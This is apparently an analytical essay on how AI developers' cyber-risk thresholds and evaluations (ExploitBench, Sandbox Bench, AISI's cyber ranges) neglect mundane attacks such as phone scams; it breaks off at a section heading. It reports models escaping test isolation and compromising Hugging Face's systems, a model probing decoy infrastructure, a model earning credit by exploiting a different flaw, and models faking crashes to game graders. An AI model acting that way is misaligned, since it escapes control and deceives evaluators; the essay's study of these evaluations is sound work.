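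Counting mass attacks towards High and not Critical probably does little damage. High requires safeguards against misuse before a model's release, and Critical also requires safeguards during development. Criminals can't use a model for mass attacks until they have access to it, so safeguards at release come early enough unless somebody steals the model first.

OpenAI's policy mentions social engineering once, in its list of "research categories", which are abilities the company considers worrying but not yet ready for thresholds. One of these is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out something like a whole cyberattack without human direction, "including successful social engineering attacks when needed". OpenAI's drafters therefore knew that a serious attack might depend on deceiving someone, but they gave that ability no threshold of its own.

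### Google and the EU: harm instead of techniques

Google defines its cyber threshold by harm and does not specify a technique. A model reaches "cyber uplift level 1" if it gives enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". This is close to the sum of added harm in the previous section, with a minimum size. The phone-scam model qualifies if its calls do enough damage. However good a model is at writing exploits, it does not qualify if nobody can do much harm with them.

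Google defines "additional" relative to a world without generative AI, which makes a large difference for phishing. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI-written messages already cause $6 billion of damage a year and a new model would raise this to $6.1 billion. Against that baseline, someone using the new model can do $6.1 billion of additional damage, although releasing it adds only $0.1 billion. Google can account for this smaller increase later, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because it may then consider whether other public models are just as capable and have weaker safeguards. A model could therefore cross the threshold because of phishing and still be released with few new protections against it.

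Google also has no lower capability level for cyber. In April 2026 it introduced "tracked capability levels" for risks that are significant but not severe, and the one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers attacks of that scale. Large volumes of ordinary cybercrime would seem to fit a level like this. Google has so far defined these levels only for those weapons and for risks from AI research and misaligned models, though it may add others.

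A test result alone cannot show whether a model has reached a threshold worded this way. Someone has to judge how much help is "sufficient" and how much harm to expect. Google starts from what it calls early warning evaluations, and if those consist mostly of exploit tasks, exploits will dominate the decision however neutral the threshold's wording is.

The wording of the EU's code of practice falls between OpenAI's and Google's. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists cyber offence as one of four kinds of risk that the code singles out. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that the evaluation group based mainly on the code, defines cyber offence as risks from enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including on critical systems. This includes significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors, or significantly increasing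 the impact they can achieve.

The phone-scam model fits the wording about barriers to entry well, since it would let people run scams who could never have deceived a clerk themselves, but it fits "sophisticated" poorly. A developer could reasonably argue that a thousand crude calls are large-scale but not sophisticated, and that the sentence about barriers only concerns sophisticated attacks. A regulator could reasonably reply that the sentence refers to malicious actors and offensive operations in general.

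The code does not prescribe any thresholds, so much depends on the ones developers write for themselves. METR's sample threshold is a model that can carry out damaging cyberattacks on its own at no more than the cost of hiring human experts. The attacks don't have to be novel or difficult, and the threshold includes cost, which is what limits attacks that need hours of work on each victim. But METR measures this by whether the model can solve, half the time, offensive cyber challenges that take a median human expert eight hours. The phone-scam model might fail all of these challenges, depending on what they contain. METR also suggests that developers consider additional thresholds based on uplift to attackers instead of full automation.

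Both Google and the EU code have a separate category for harmful manipulation, so deception in a cyberattack could be missed by both the cyber and manipulation categories. The code's definition of manipulation concerns large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. Google's, which it calls exploratory, concerns changing people's beliefs and behaviour in "identified high stakes contexts". A phone call that deceives an accounts clerk doesn't clearly fit either definition. If one team tests manipulation with political persuasion and another tests cyber with exploits, neither will test that kind of call.

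### Anthropic and the US government

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), dated 13 February, still listed a cyber entry for Anthropic. The entry described the ability to greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, and its examples were novel zero-day exploit chains, complex malware and extensive, hard-to-detect intrusions. Eleven days later, Anthropic (2026) brought in a complete rewrite of its policy. Version 3.4, in force since July, has no threshold for cyberattacks. It has two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings and one for automated research.

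Anthropic also addresses cyber risk outside its main policy. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that the company classifies cyber-related requests to its model Fable 5 to allow, monitor or block them. Anthropic also describes a tiered system for evaluating cyber offence in its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document that it wrote to comply with a Californian law. But outsiders can't tell from the main policy whether a model's skill at deception would lead to the same safeguards as skill with exploits.

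The US threshold is even harder to examine because the assessment process is classified. In June 2026 President Trump ordered several agencies to develop this process for assessing models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to determine when a model should count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes that decision in consultation with other officials. Developers may then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence.

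"Advanced cyber capabilities" is a vague term, but the rest of the order suggests what it might cover. The president also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, and asked officials to look for grant money for AI tools that detect flaws. On law enforcement, the order directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, under statutes that include those on identity fraud and wire fraud. The order's technical measures thus emphasise software flaws, while deception is left mostly to prosecutors, though the classified tests may be broader.

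Officials finished the voluntary framework for testing AI models in August. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had not released it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) cites a person familiar with the briefing who said that neither "state-of-the-art capabilities" nor "national security risks" had a clear definition.

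If these accounts are right, the framework is badly suited to catching cheap mass attacks, whatever the classified tests contain. A criminal who wants to make thousands of scam calls can use any model that is cheap and good enough, even if it isn't state of the art. An open model would be especially convenient because the criminal could run it without the developer's monitoring.

### Severe harm and common crime

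The companies would probably reply that they never meant these policies to cover common crime. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It adds that its other safety measures deal with many lesser harms, and that it set a high threshold so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. Anthropic refers to existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems, and leaves other concerns to its usage policy and research. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it had sharpened its definitions to identify the critical threats that need the most rigorous governance.

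This is a good answer to anyone who argues from breach counts, and the size of OpenAI's threshold strengthens it. It would take 500,000 successful attacks at $400,000 each to cause $200 billion of damage. A model that tripled the $20.9 billion of internet crime losses in the FBI's 2025 data would add about $42 billion a year, still well short of that total.

But it would add $209 billion in five years. OpenAI's definition sets no time limit and leaves open whether the damage has to come from a single event. One of its criteria for tracking a risk is that the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy, which suggests the drafters were thinking of sudden disasters. But the risk they attach to High is a growing volume of existing attacks, which suggests damage that accumulates. The Frontier Model Forum treats it as an open question for the industry whether help that many novices share, and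 that might together tip the balance towards attackers, should count in the same way as help that lets one attacker cause a disaster. The reply about severe harm works only if the drafters decide to count just the help that lets one attacker cause a disaster.

The reply also doesn't explain the word "hardened". Severe harm does not require a well-defended victim. The president's order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the critical infrastructure operators that need better access to security tools. Shutting down a thousand small hospitals on the same night could kill many people, but a model that did it by stealing passwords would not meet either of OpenAI's Critical conditions.

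A target's hardness makes more sense as a sign that an ability is new. Attackers can already break into small hospitals, so a model that helps them do so may change little, whereas few people can break into a fully updated browser. OpenAI requires that a tracked risk be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause the outcome with existing tools, such as those of 2021, and without frontier AI. An outcome also counts as new if AI makes it possible at a new scale, for a new kind of attacker or at a new cost. By that standard, attacking a thousand rural hospitals at once is new even though attacking one is not. OpenAI's criteria therefore cover a kind of attack that its Critical threshold leaves out.

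A better defence of the exploit clauses is that the attacker might be the model itself. OpenAI warns that a model able to get around sandboxes and monitoring could undermine its control over every other risk. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal tests with reduced safeguards in which the company's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems belonging to another AI company, Hugging Face. Statistics on how criminals break into small businesses have little bearing on that danger. But a model can escape through a leaked password or a careless permission as well as through a new exploit, so this defence supports testing whether a model can escape by any route.

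Other companies' policies on severe harm treat mundane attacks very differently from one another. In the Frontier Model Forum's February list, a model meets Amazon's threshold if it helps a moderately skilled person discover new, high-value flaws and automate their exploitation. The phone-scam model could never meet it, however much damage it did. Microsoft names phishing and social engineering, but only at its Medium level, below High and Critical. Its High level covers help with highly destructive attacks through zero-day exploits, malware "or other tactics", so a mundane attack could qualify if it were destructive enough.

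Meta has thresholds for breaking into a well-protected corporate network, for finding and exploiting critical zero-day flaws, and for causing "widespread economic damage" through "scaled long form fraud and scams". The fraud threshold covers at least the fraud the phone-scam model could commit, and it requires neither a new method nor a well-protected victim. OpenAI credits Meta's framework as a partial source for its own criteria on which risks to track, but it did not adopt a similar fraud threshold.

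## Tests of finding flaws and writing exploits

OpenAI describes the tests behind Astra's Critical rating in the model's system card, a document that developers publish alongside a new model. The company ran six automated tests, had its own experts supervise attacks on real software, and worked with an outside lab, Irregular. Four of the automated tests are public benchmarks, and the other two, Sandbox Bench and a refreshed version of ExploitBench, are OpenAI's own.

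| Test | Material | What the model has to do | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 known flaws in V8 | Write an exploit, given a description and the patch | Known-flaw exploits |
| ExploitBench, internal refresh | 20 newer V8 flaws | The same | Known-flaw exploits |
| ExploitGym | 869 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel | Turn an input that triggers the flaw into a working exploit | Known-flaw exploits |
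| SEC-bench Pro | 183 known flaws in the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox | Find a flaw and trigger it | Finding flaws |
| SRE-Bench | 262 compiled files made from 19 private programs | Work out how a program behaves without its source code | Reverse engineering |
| Sandbox Bench | 22 targets modelled on parts of OpenAI's internal systems | Find a flaw and exploit it | Mostly novel exploits |

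Only Sandbox Bench mainly requires novel exploits. Three of the others belong to the middle class, newly written exploits for known flaws. The objection that evaluations give too much weight to novel exploits therefore doesn't apply to most of this list, though its critics are right that exploits dominate it. None of the six tests requires the model to steal a password, deceive anyone or take advantage of a misconfiguration.

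The tests also cover a narrow range of software. Three of the six consist entirely of flaws in JavaScript engines, and flaws in one such engine, V8, make up a fifth of ExploitGym.

OpenAI retired a set of internal capture-the-flag tasks and CVE-Bench, the benchmark of flaws in web applications, both of which it had used to assess the High level. Both had become saturated, meaning that strong models score too close to the maximum for the results to show which is better. OpenAI also dropped the VulnLMP evaluation in favour of the newer tests.

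### ExploitBench's scoring

Many earlier benchmarks count a crash as a successful exploit. Lee and Brumley (2026) object in *ExploitBench* that the hard part is turning the crash into control of the program. Anthropic likewise says that a proof of concept, a small program that triggers a flaw, shows that an attacker can reach the bug but not that the attacker could do any harm with it.

Lee and Brumley divide the work into 16 capabilities in five groups. In the lowest group, the model's code only reaches the faulty part of V8. In the second, it makes the faulty version behave differently from the repaired one, for example by crashing it. In the third, the model gains some control over memory inside V8's sandbox, which is meant to contain an attack. In the fourth, it can read or change memory outside the sandbox. In the highest group, it takes over the program and runs code of its choosing.

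A model's score for a flaw is the share of the 16 capabilities it demonstrates, except that running its own code earns full credit. OpenAI pools five attempts at each flaw, counting a capability if the model demonstrates it in any attempt, and then averages the scores over the 41 flaws. If a model runs its own code in one attempt and demonstrates only four capabilities in each of the others, OpenAI's method gives it 100% for that flaw. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, charts the average over attempts, which would be 40% in this example. The average is a better guide to what happens on a single try, while pooling is more relevant for an attacker who can easily keep trying.

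Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. Full credit requires code execution, so Astra must have achieved it in all 41 tasks. In May 2026, none of the eight publicly available models that Lee and Brumley tested had achieved code execution for any flaw under their standard setup. GPT-5.5 did so for one flaw when it ran inside OpenAI's own coding tool, and Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, did so for 18. The comparison with Astra is rough, because Lee and Brumley pooled three attempts and OpenAI pooled five on its own infrastructure, but the gap between 18 and 41 is too large for those differences to explain.

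OpenAI thinks the perfect score may be inflated, because Astra could have learned about these flaws in training. In one task, Astra received the description and patch for a V8 flaw and failed to exploit it. It then recalled a different V8 flaw, sketched an exploit based on that one, and got its code to run. It received full credit without exploiting the assigned flaw. Memory can't explain the whole score, since The Decoder reports that the benchmark includes flaws with no public exploit or bug report.

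The internal refresh is better evidence. Its 20 high-severity flaws became public only after Astra's knowledge cutoff, so the model could not have read about them in training. OpenAI reports that Astra ran its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, while generating far less text. In this test, Astra also found and used two previously unreported flaws. Two cases are not many, but they suggest that the skill these tests measure carries over to novel exploits, even though the assigned flaws are all known.

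### Attacks on real software

To rate Astra Critical, OpenAI needed evidence about unknown flaws in well-protected systems. Sandbox Bench comes closer to providing this than ExploitBench does. Astra succeeded on 10 of the benchmark's 22 targets and Sol on one. Astra's successes covered four of the five runtimes (software that executes other programs), five of the 14 parsers (which read files in particular formats) and one of the three proxies (which control outgoing traffic). But OpenAI does not rely on this layer of software for its security, because further barriers such as virtual machines surround it.

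The most direct evidence comes from tests that OpenAI's experts supervised. They gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating system's kernel, the core that controls the rest of the system, and told it to find unknown flaws and break in. Astra had web access, ordinary research tools and up to 64 helper agents. The experts watched for safety problems and checked the results but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research.

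After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts then discovered that the version they had given Astra lacked some of the protections in the official release, so they asked it to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. The finished exploit ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page file. On the operating system, Astra got from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine in less than 12 hours.

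Irregular tested Astra on a wider range of real targets. Its FrontierCyber suite uses current software and hardware, and the model gets an objective, but the targets have no planted flaw or intended route. Some tasks may require finding a new flaw, while others can be solved with a known one. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol. In one challenge, Astra found a flaw in a widely used open-source database that would let anyone with network access to a vulnerable server run commands on it.

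| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so Irregular's predictions only loosely match how difficult the challenges are for models. Because of this, and because there are only seven Elite challenges, the zero in the last row is weaker evidence of a limit than it looks.

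Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, whereas OpenAI's experts saw Astra defeat the official release of a hardened browser. Different test conditions may explain the difference. When Astra exploited a browser's JavaScript engine in FrontierCyber, Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox, and it notes that in normal use an attacker would need a second exploit to escape the sandbox. Astra did escape the sandbox in OpenAI's test, but it had 41 hours and up to 64 helpers. With less time or fewer helpers, it might well have completed only part of the attack.

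The rating therefore involves some extrapolation, because OpenAI's threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems and its experts reported success against two. OpenAI is withholding the names of those systems while their makers fix the flaws, and outsiders can't repeat the tests. Still, extrapolating toward caution seems sensible. The rating led to stronger safeguards, and a developer that waited for successes against dozens of hardened systems would have applied them very late.

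### Finding flaws and exploiting them

In its September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also names ExploitBench and ExploitGym, along with two tests of its own. In one of its own tests, Anthropic has its models attack roughly a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst crash they cause on a five-step scale, from a basic crash to complete control over what the program does next.

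The other test uses flaws in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times and came close another 29 times.

A hostile blog post, flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, quotes Anthropic's own system card on the limits of this test and argues that they discredit the result. The target was the JavaScript engine in a container, without the browser's process sandbox. Opus 4.6 had already found the crashes, which fell into only 50 categories, so many of the 181 successes probably used the same flaws. Mythos Preview therefore neither found these flaws nor broke into a normal copy of Firefox. But Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice at the same task, so the result is still good evidence that Anthropic's models had become much better at writing exploits.

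Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from broader evidence. It combines about 15 benchmarks into one index and finds that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (plausible range three to 13 months), while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because they had seen results for an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the maximum on older tests.

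The index has the emphasis that critics complain about. Epoch AI acknowledges that most of the index's benchmarks measure how well models write exploits. Three involve longer operations, such as working through a simulated network, and one tests defence. None tests whether a model can deceive a person.

It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was also much better at *finding* flaws. Strong models had already saturated every benchmark for this that Epoch AI could find, so it counted the serious flaws that 21 large organisations disclosed. The number was 142% above the 2025 average in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, just after Anthropic had given selected companies access to the model. But Anthropic had also offered them up to $100 million in credits to use it. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent as much running them.

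The experience of individual projects is inconclusive. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than the AI scanners the project had used before. In *Myths in R2Land*, the developer known as pancake (2026) reports much better results for radare2, a reverse-engineering tool that he maintains largely alone. After he had fixed everything that OpenAI's Daybreak programme found, Anthropic's scanner sent him 372 more reports in October, and he found no false positives among them. But he gives much of the credit to the software around the model, which builds the program, reproduces each crash and checks it. Radare2 is also a hobby project, so it is likely to have more flaws left to find than curl.

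The skills of finding flaws and exploiting them can develop separately. SecurityWeek reports that on Anthropic's test with open-source projects, Claude Opus 5 finds flaws almost as often as Mythos 5 but is much worse at turning them into working exploits. Anthropic says this is deliberate, and has avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks. A test that combined both skills in one score would hide this difference. The difference matters because a defender often only needs to find a flaw to fix it.

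Later versions of Mythos have improved by smaller steps. Anthropic rated Mythos 5 far better than Opus 4.8 at writing exploits but only modestly better than Mythos Preview. The newest version, Mythos 5.2, came out in November. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic again measured an improvement in finding flaws.

When Lee and Brumley tested models in May, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gained some control inside V8's sandbox for 16 flaws, more than any other public model under the standard setup, but it never escaped the sandbox. They also ran the test with automatic reminders, for example to submit partial work when the model seemed stuck. With the reminders, Gemini's count fell to eight, partly because technical failures ended more of its runs early, while GPT-5.5's rose from 13 to 22. This change in setup reversed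 the order of the two models, which is a good reason not to read much into small differences between results that companies obtain with their own setups.

### Why developers like these tests

A computer can check whether an exploit works. In ExploitBench, the grading program generates a random string, and the exploit has to make the operating system rename part of the running program to match it. Ordinary JavaScript can't do this, so a match means the attacker's own code ran. The grader repeats the check with new random values to catch exploits that only work by luck. Lee and Brumley could therefore run 2,337 trials without having a human or AI judge whether an exploit had worked.

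The phone call to the accounts clerk is much harder to test. Researchers would need people who could agree to take part and answer the phone without becoming too suspicious to behave normally. Some clerks would give up their password on one day and not on another. Researchers would also have to recruit new people for the next model, because the first group would know the trick, whereas they can rerun an exploit test the same afternoon.

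Exploit tests can be hard to score and interpret. Lee and Brumley had to block two kinds of cheating in early versions of their test, including a way for the model to fake a crash by quitting with the right error code. OpenAI found that SEC-bench Pro's public grader could not reliably identify which flaw a model had triggered, so it had an AI agent review the model's work. ExploitGym also relies on an AI judge to confirm that the model used the intended flaw. Its creators told Epoch AI that only 60% to 70% of the flaws in the original version allowed an attacker to run code. A perfect attacker would therefore have scored about 65%, and someone who didn't know this could easily think that such a score left a lot of room for improvement.

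The other attraction is that testers can make exploit tasks very difficult and give credit for partial progress. If ExploitBench had counted only complete exploits, Claude Opus 4.7 and the much smaller Haiku 4.5 would both have scored zero in May. Lee and Brumley's graded scale showed that Opus had gained some control over memory for 12 flaws and Haiku for none. The scale also showed that Mythos Preview got stuck at V8's sandbox. It gained some control over memory for 35 flaws but got outside the sandbox for only 21, and it achieved code execution for 18 of those.

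Even so, Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench by the start of September, less than four months after Lee and Brumley published it in mid-May. OpenAI responded by using newer flaws of the same kind and attacking real software, where nobody knows in advance how many flaws there are. FrontierCyber still has 140 challenges that Astra didn't solve.

This cycle changes what the tests cover. When a test of web applications becomes too easy, the obvious replacement is a test of browsers and kernels, because it measures a similar skill on harder targets. CVE-Bench was part of the evidence for the High level, and the tests that replaced it are further from the software an ordinary company puts on the internet. Epoch AI also describes 15 simulated networks, with misconfigurations as well as flaws to exploit, on which OpenAI tested earlier models. OpenAI does not list these networks among its tests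 for Astra, and it left the testing of multi-step operations to Irregular.

OpenAI can fairly reply that it already treats its models as High, so it has little reason to keep testing whether they qualify. Retiring a saturated test makes sense if the purpose is to detect the next threshold. But saturation means that many models now have the ability, which may make it matter more for the amount of crime. Developers who replace each easy test with a harder one of the same kind will learn much more about the most difficult attacks than about those that have just become easy.

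### From a high score to a real attack

ExploitBench is most realistic as a test of what an attacker could do on the day a patch comes out. Astra's results on the 20 newer flaws are therefore direct evidence about exploits for known flaws. They are less relevant to the slow-patching organisations in Verizon's data, because browsers mostly update themselves, while a neglected web application can stay vulnerable for months.

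Running code inside V8 is also only part of an attack on a browser. OpenAI notes that the benchmark does not use a complete, normally installed browser, and The Decoder adds that it does not measure whether a model can turn an exploit into a finished weapon. An attacker would also need a way out of the browser's own sandbox, a victim who opens the page, and a plan for what to do on the victim's computer. Astra supplied the sandbox escape in the expert-led test. Neither the benchmark nor the expert-led test involved persuading somebody to open the page.

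Laboratory conditions also help the model by letting it crash the target repeatedly without alerting a security team. In most of these tests it also has the source code, which an attacker may not have for commercial products. Having the source code seems to be becoming less of an advantage. In SRE-Bench, where the model works only with compiled programs, Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for Sol.

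The expert-led tests may understate the danger in one respect. OpenAI writes that in most research of this kind today, a person directs the AI and keeps it away from dead ends. Its experts were not allowed to do this, because the tests were meant to show what Astra could achieve alone. A skilled attacker would be free to guide the model. None of the tests measures how much such an attacker gains from the model, because none has a comparison group that works without it.

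The scores also leave out cost, which affects how many attackers would try. Mythos Preview's runs on ExploitBench cost $204 on average. It had three runs at each of the 41 flaws and fully exploited 18 of them, so each full exploit cost about $1,400. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for one of these flaws, even after the patch is out. Irregular estimated that, across all its tests, a success cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol, assuming the same price per unit of text. A two-thirds drop in a model's cost could lead to many more attacks even if its score stayed the same.

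Most customers can't use the abilities that these tests measure. OpenAI's published results for Astra are for Daybreak Blue, its restricted programme for defensive security work, not the default version. In tests where people try to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol 59%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which the same underlying model is available to everyone as Fable, with strong safeguards, and to approved organisations as Mythos. Testing without the safeguards is the right way to decide how strong they should be, but Astra's 100% doesn't measure the help that a criminal with an ordinary account would get.

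The ability to find flaws and write exploits carries over to real systems. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while taking ExploitGym. OpenAI later built a test with decoys to see whether its models would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing the assigned task. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

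A high score is therefore a serious warning, but a low score does little to show that a model is safe, since the phone-scam model would probably score close to zero on all six of OpenAI's automated tests.

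## Tests of the other steps in an attack

OpenAI's tests for Astra leave out most of the steps in an intrusion other than exploiting flaws, but other evaluators test those steps. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines new models, used to rely on public capture-the-flag tasks. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that these were too simple and unrealistic, and represented a defender's monitoring poorly. AISI then began building its own cyber ranges. Results from two of them, The Last Ones and Zero Energy, are now among the best evidence on whether models can do the mundane parts of an intrusion.

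### The Last Ones

The Last Ones is a simulated company network of about 20 machines on four subnets, or separate sections. Attacking it from start to finish takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model can reach the network at the outset but, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* explains, it has no login details. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* lists the stages in order, and their names give a fair idea of what each one requires:

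| Stage | What the attacker probably needs most |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Neither an exploit nor a password |
| Web exploitation | An exploit |
| Credential theft | Passwords or keys that an intruder can reach |
| Lateral movement (from machine to machine) | Stolen credentials and weak access rules |
| Reverse engineering | Analysis of a program, often to prepare an exploit |
| Command-and-control exploitation | An exploit |
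| Compromise of the system that builds and releases the company's software | Stolen credentials or excessive permissions |
| Copying out the data | The access already gained |

This sorting is rough because one stage can involve both kinds of work. But a model good only at exploits would get stuck at credential theft, and one good only at reusing passwords would get stuck at web exploitation, the stage before. AISI also deliberately built the attack route into the network, so a model can finish without a novel exploit in the strict sense.

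The range resembles the invented attack on the machine-parts company more closely than any of OpenAI's six automated tests, but it starts after the phone call to the accounts clerk. AISI gives the model access to the network, so the range doesn't test how well a model gets in, which is the step that breach statistics mostly count. *AgentCyberRange* starts earlier, but there the model gets in by exploiting a web application.

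In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 then finished it in 2 of 10, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 of 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview. In July, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can now download. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* also includes newer figures for the leading American models.

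| Model | Complete runs | Average progress, out of 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 | – |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | – |
| Most capable US models, July 2026 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |
| GLM-5.2 (downloadable) | – | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (downloadable) | 1 of 10 | 17 |

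Ten runs are too few to rank models that score close together. Three successes in ten runs are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so 3 successes against 2 doesn't show which model is better. The rise in average progress from 16 steps to 28.5 is more informative. If anything, it understates the improvement, because the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge.

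Part of the difference between models may come from how much computing AISI lets them use. In April, AISI allowed 100 million tokens (units of text) per run and expected Mythos Preview to get further with more. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. On The Last Ones, three of the five models in the paper were still improving at the largest budget, but Mythos Preview had levelled off a little short of the end. The newer version of Mythos Preview did twice as well within the usual limit.

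The network in The Last Ones has no defenders or security software, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks once it has access. The machine-parts company fits that description well. For ordinary businesses, this result probably matters more than a perfect score on browser exploits.

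### What Kimi K3 could do without a full exploit

Kimi K3 is the closest example in these tests of a model that is mediocre at exploits and decent at the other steps of an attack. On ExploitBench it scored 32% and never ran its own code in any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average. Kimi K3 still completed the whole 32-step intrusion once. Someone who saw only its record of full exploits could easily have concluded that it was harmless.

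However, the models rank in the same order on both tests. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench and reached step 11 on the other test, Kimi K3 did better on both, and the leading American models were well ahead of either. If that pattern holds generally, exploit scores are a decent proxy for the skills they don't measure, and critics have less reason to worry. But this is only three points of comparison, and all these models are generalists whose abilities tend to rise together. A model trained specifically for scams or for moving through networks might not fit the pattern.

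The evaluators' headline figures also rely on exploits even where range results exist. AISI and CAISI based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber capability on ExploitBench alone, because the way the model was hosted limited which tests they could run. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It used only its narrow tasks, which test skills such as reverse engineering and web exploitation, and left out its ranges because it had only two. The trend therefore gives little information about mundane work, although AISI has tested such work.

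Unlike exploit scores, range tests show the price of an attempt. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts a full-length run at about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another downloadable model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model doesn't get as far as the other two, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus 4.6. An attacker looking for the weakest of 70 small companies might prefer that.

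### Zero Energy

AISI's hardest range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. The network has many of the defences that experts recommend, including a dedicated workstation for administrators and signed or encrypted internal traffic. Nobody deliberately added a way in. The model starts without a login and has to recover the research division's administrator password, in the scrambled form that Windows stores.

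AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that both models had solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the counts as 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had expected the range to last much longer.

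*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes how the models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, rather than getting through with old passwords. The work drew on cryptography and operating system internals, and AISI had seen nothing like it in its earlier ranges. This is much closer to exploit research than to what happened at the machine-parts company. When models began to solve The Last Ones, AISI replaced it with a network where the easy routes were closed, much as OpenAI replaced its test of web applications with tests of browsers.

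Zero Energy still contained a mundane error. A misconfigured router let the model pose as a machine inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI had not intended this, and it makes the result somewhat less impressive as a test of hardened targets. It also suggests that such mistakes are common. If specialists can leave one in a small network after five months of work, networks that grew over 20 years without review must contain plenty.

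Zero Energy has endpoint protection, which is software that watches each machine for signs of attack, but no human or AI security team. AISI also had to switch off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it worked badly inside the simulation. The simulation has no real users to deceive and no cloud identity services, which most organisations now use for logins. Most real companies would be easier to attack in some respects, for example because a criminal could deceive employees by phone, and harder in others, because someone might notice a break-in that lasts 15 hours.

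AISI takes the results as support for OpenAI's view that both models are Critical. They bear mostly on the strategy condition in OpenAI's policy, which concerns end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. Browser exploits were weak evidence that a model met that condition, so the range fills a gap in the case for the rating. But neither the range nor the condition covers attacks on badly defended networks.

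### Adding a defender

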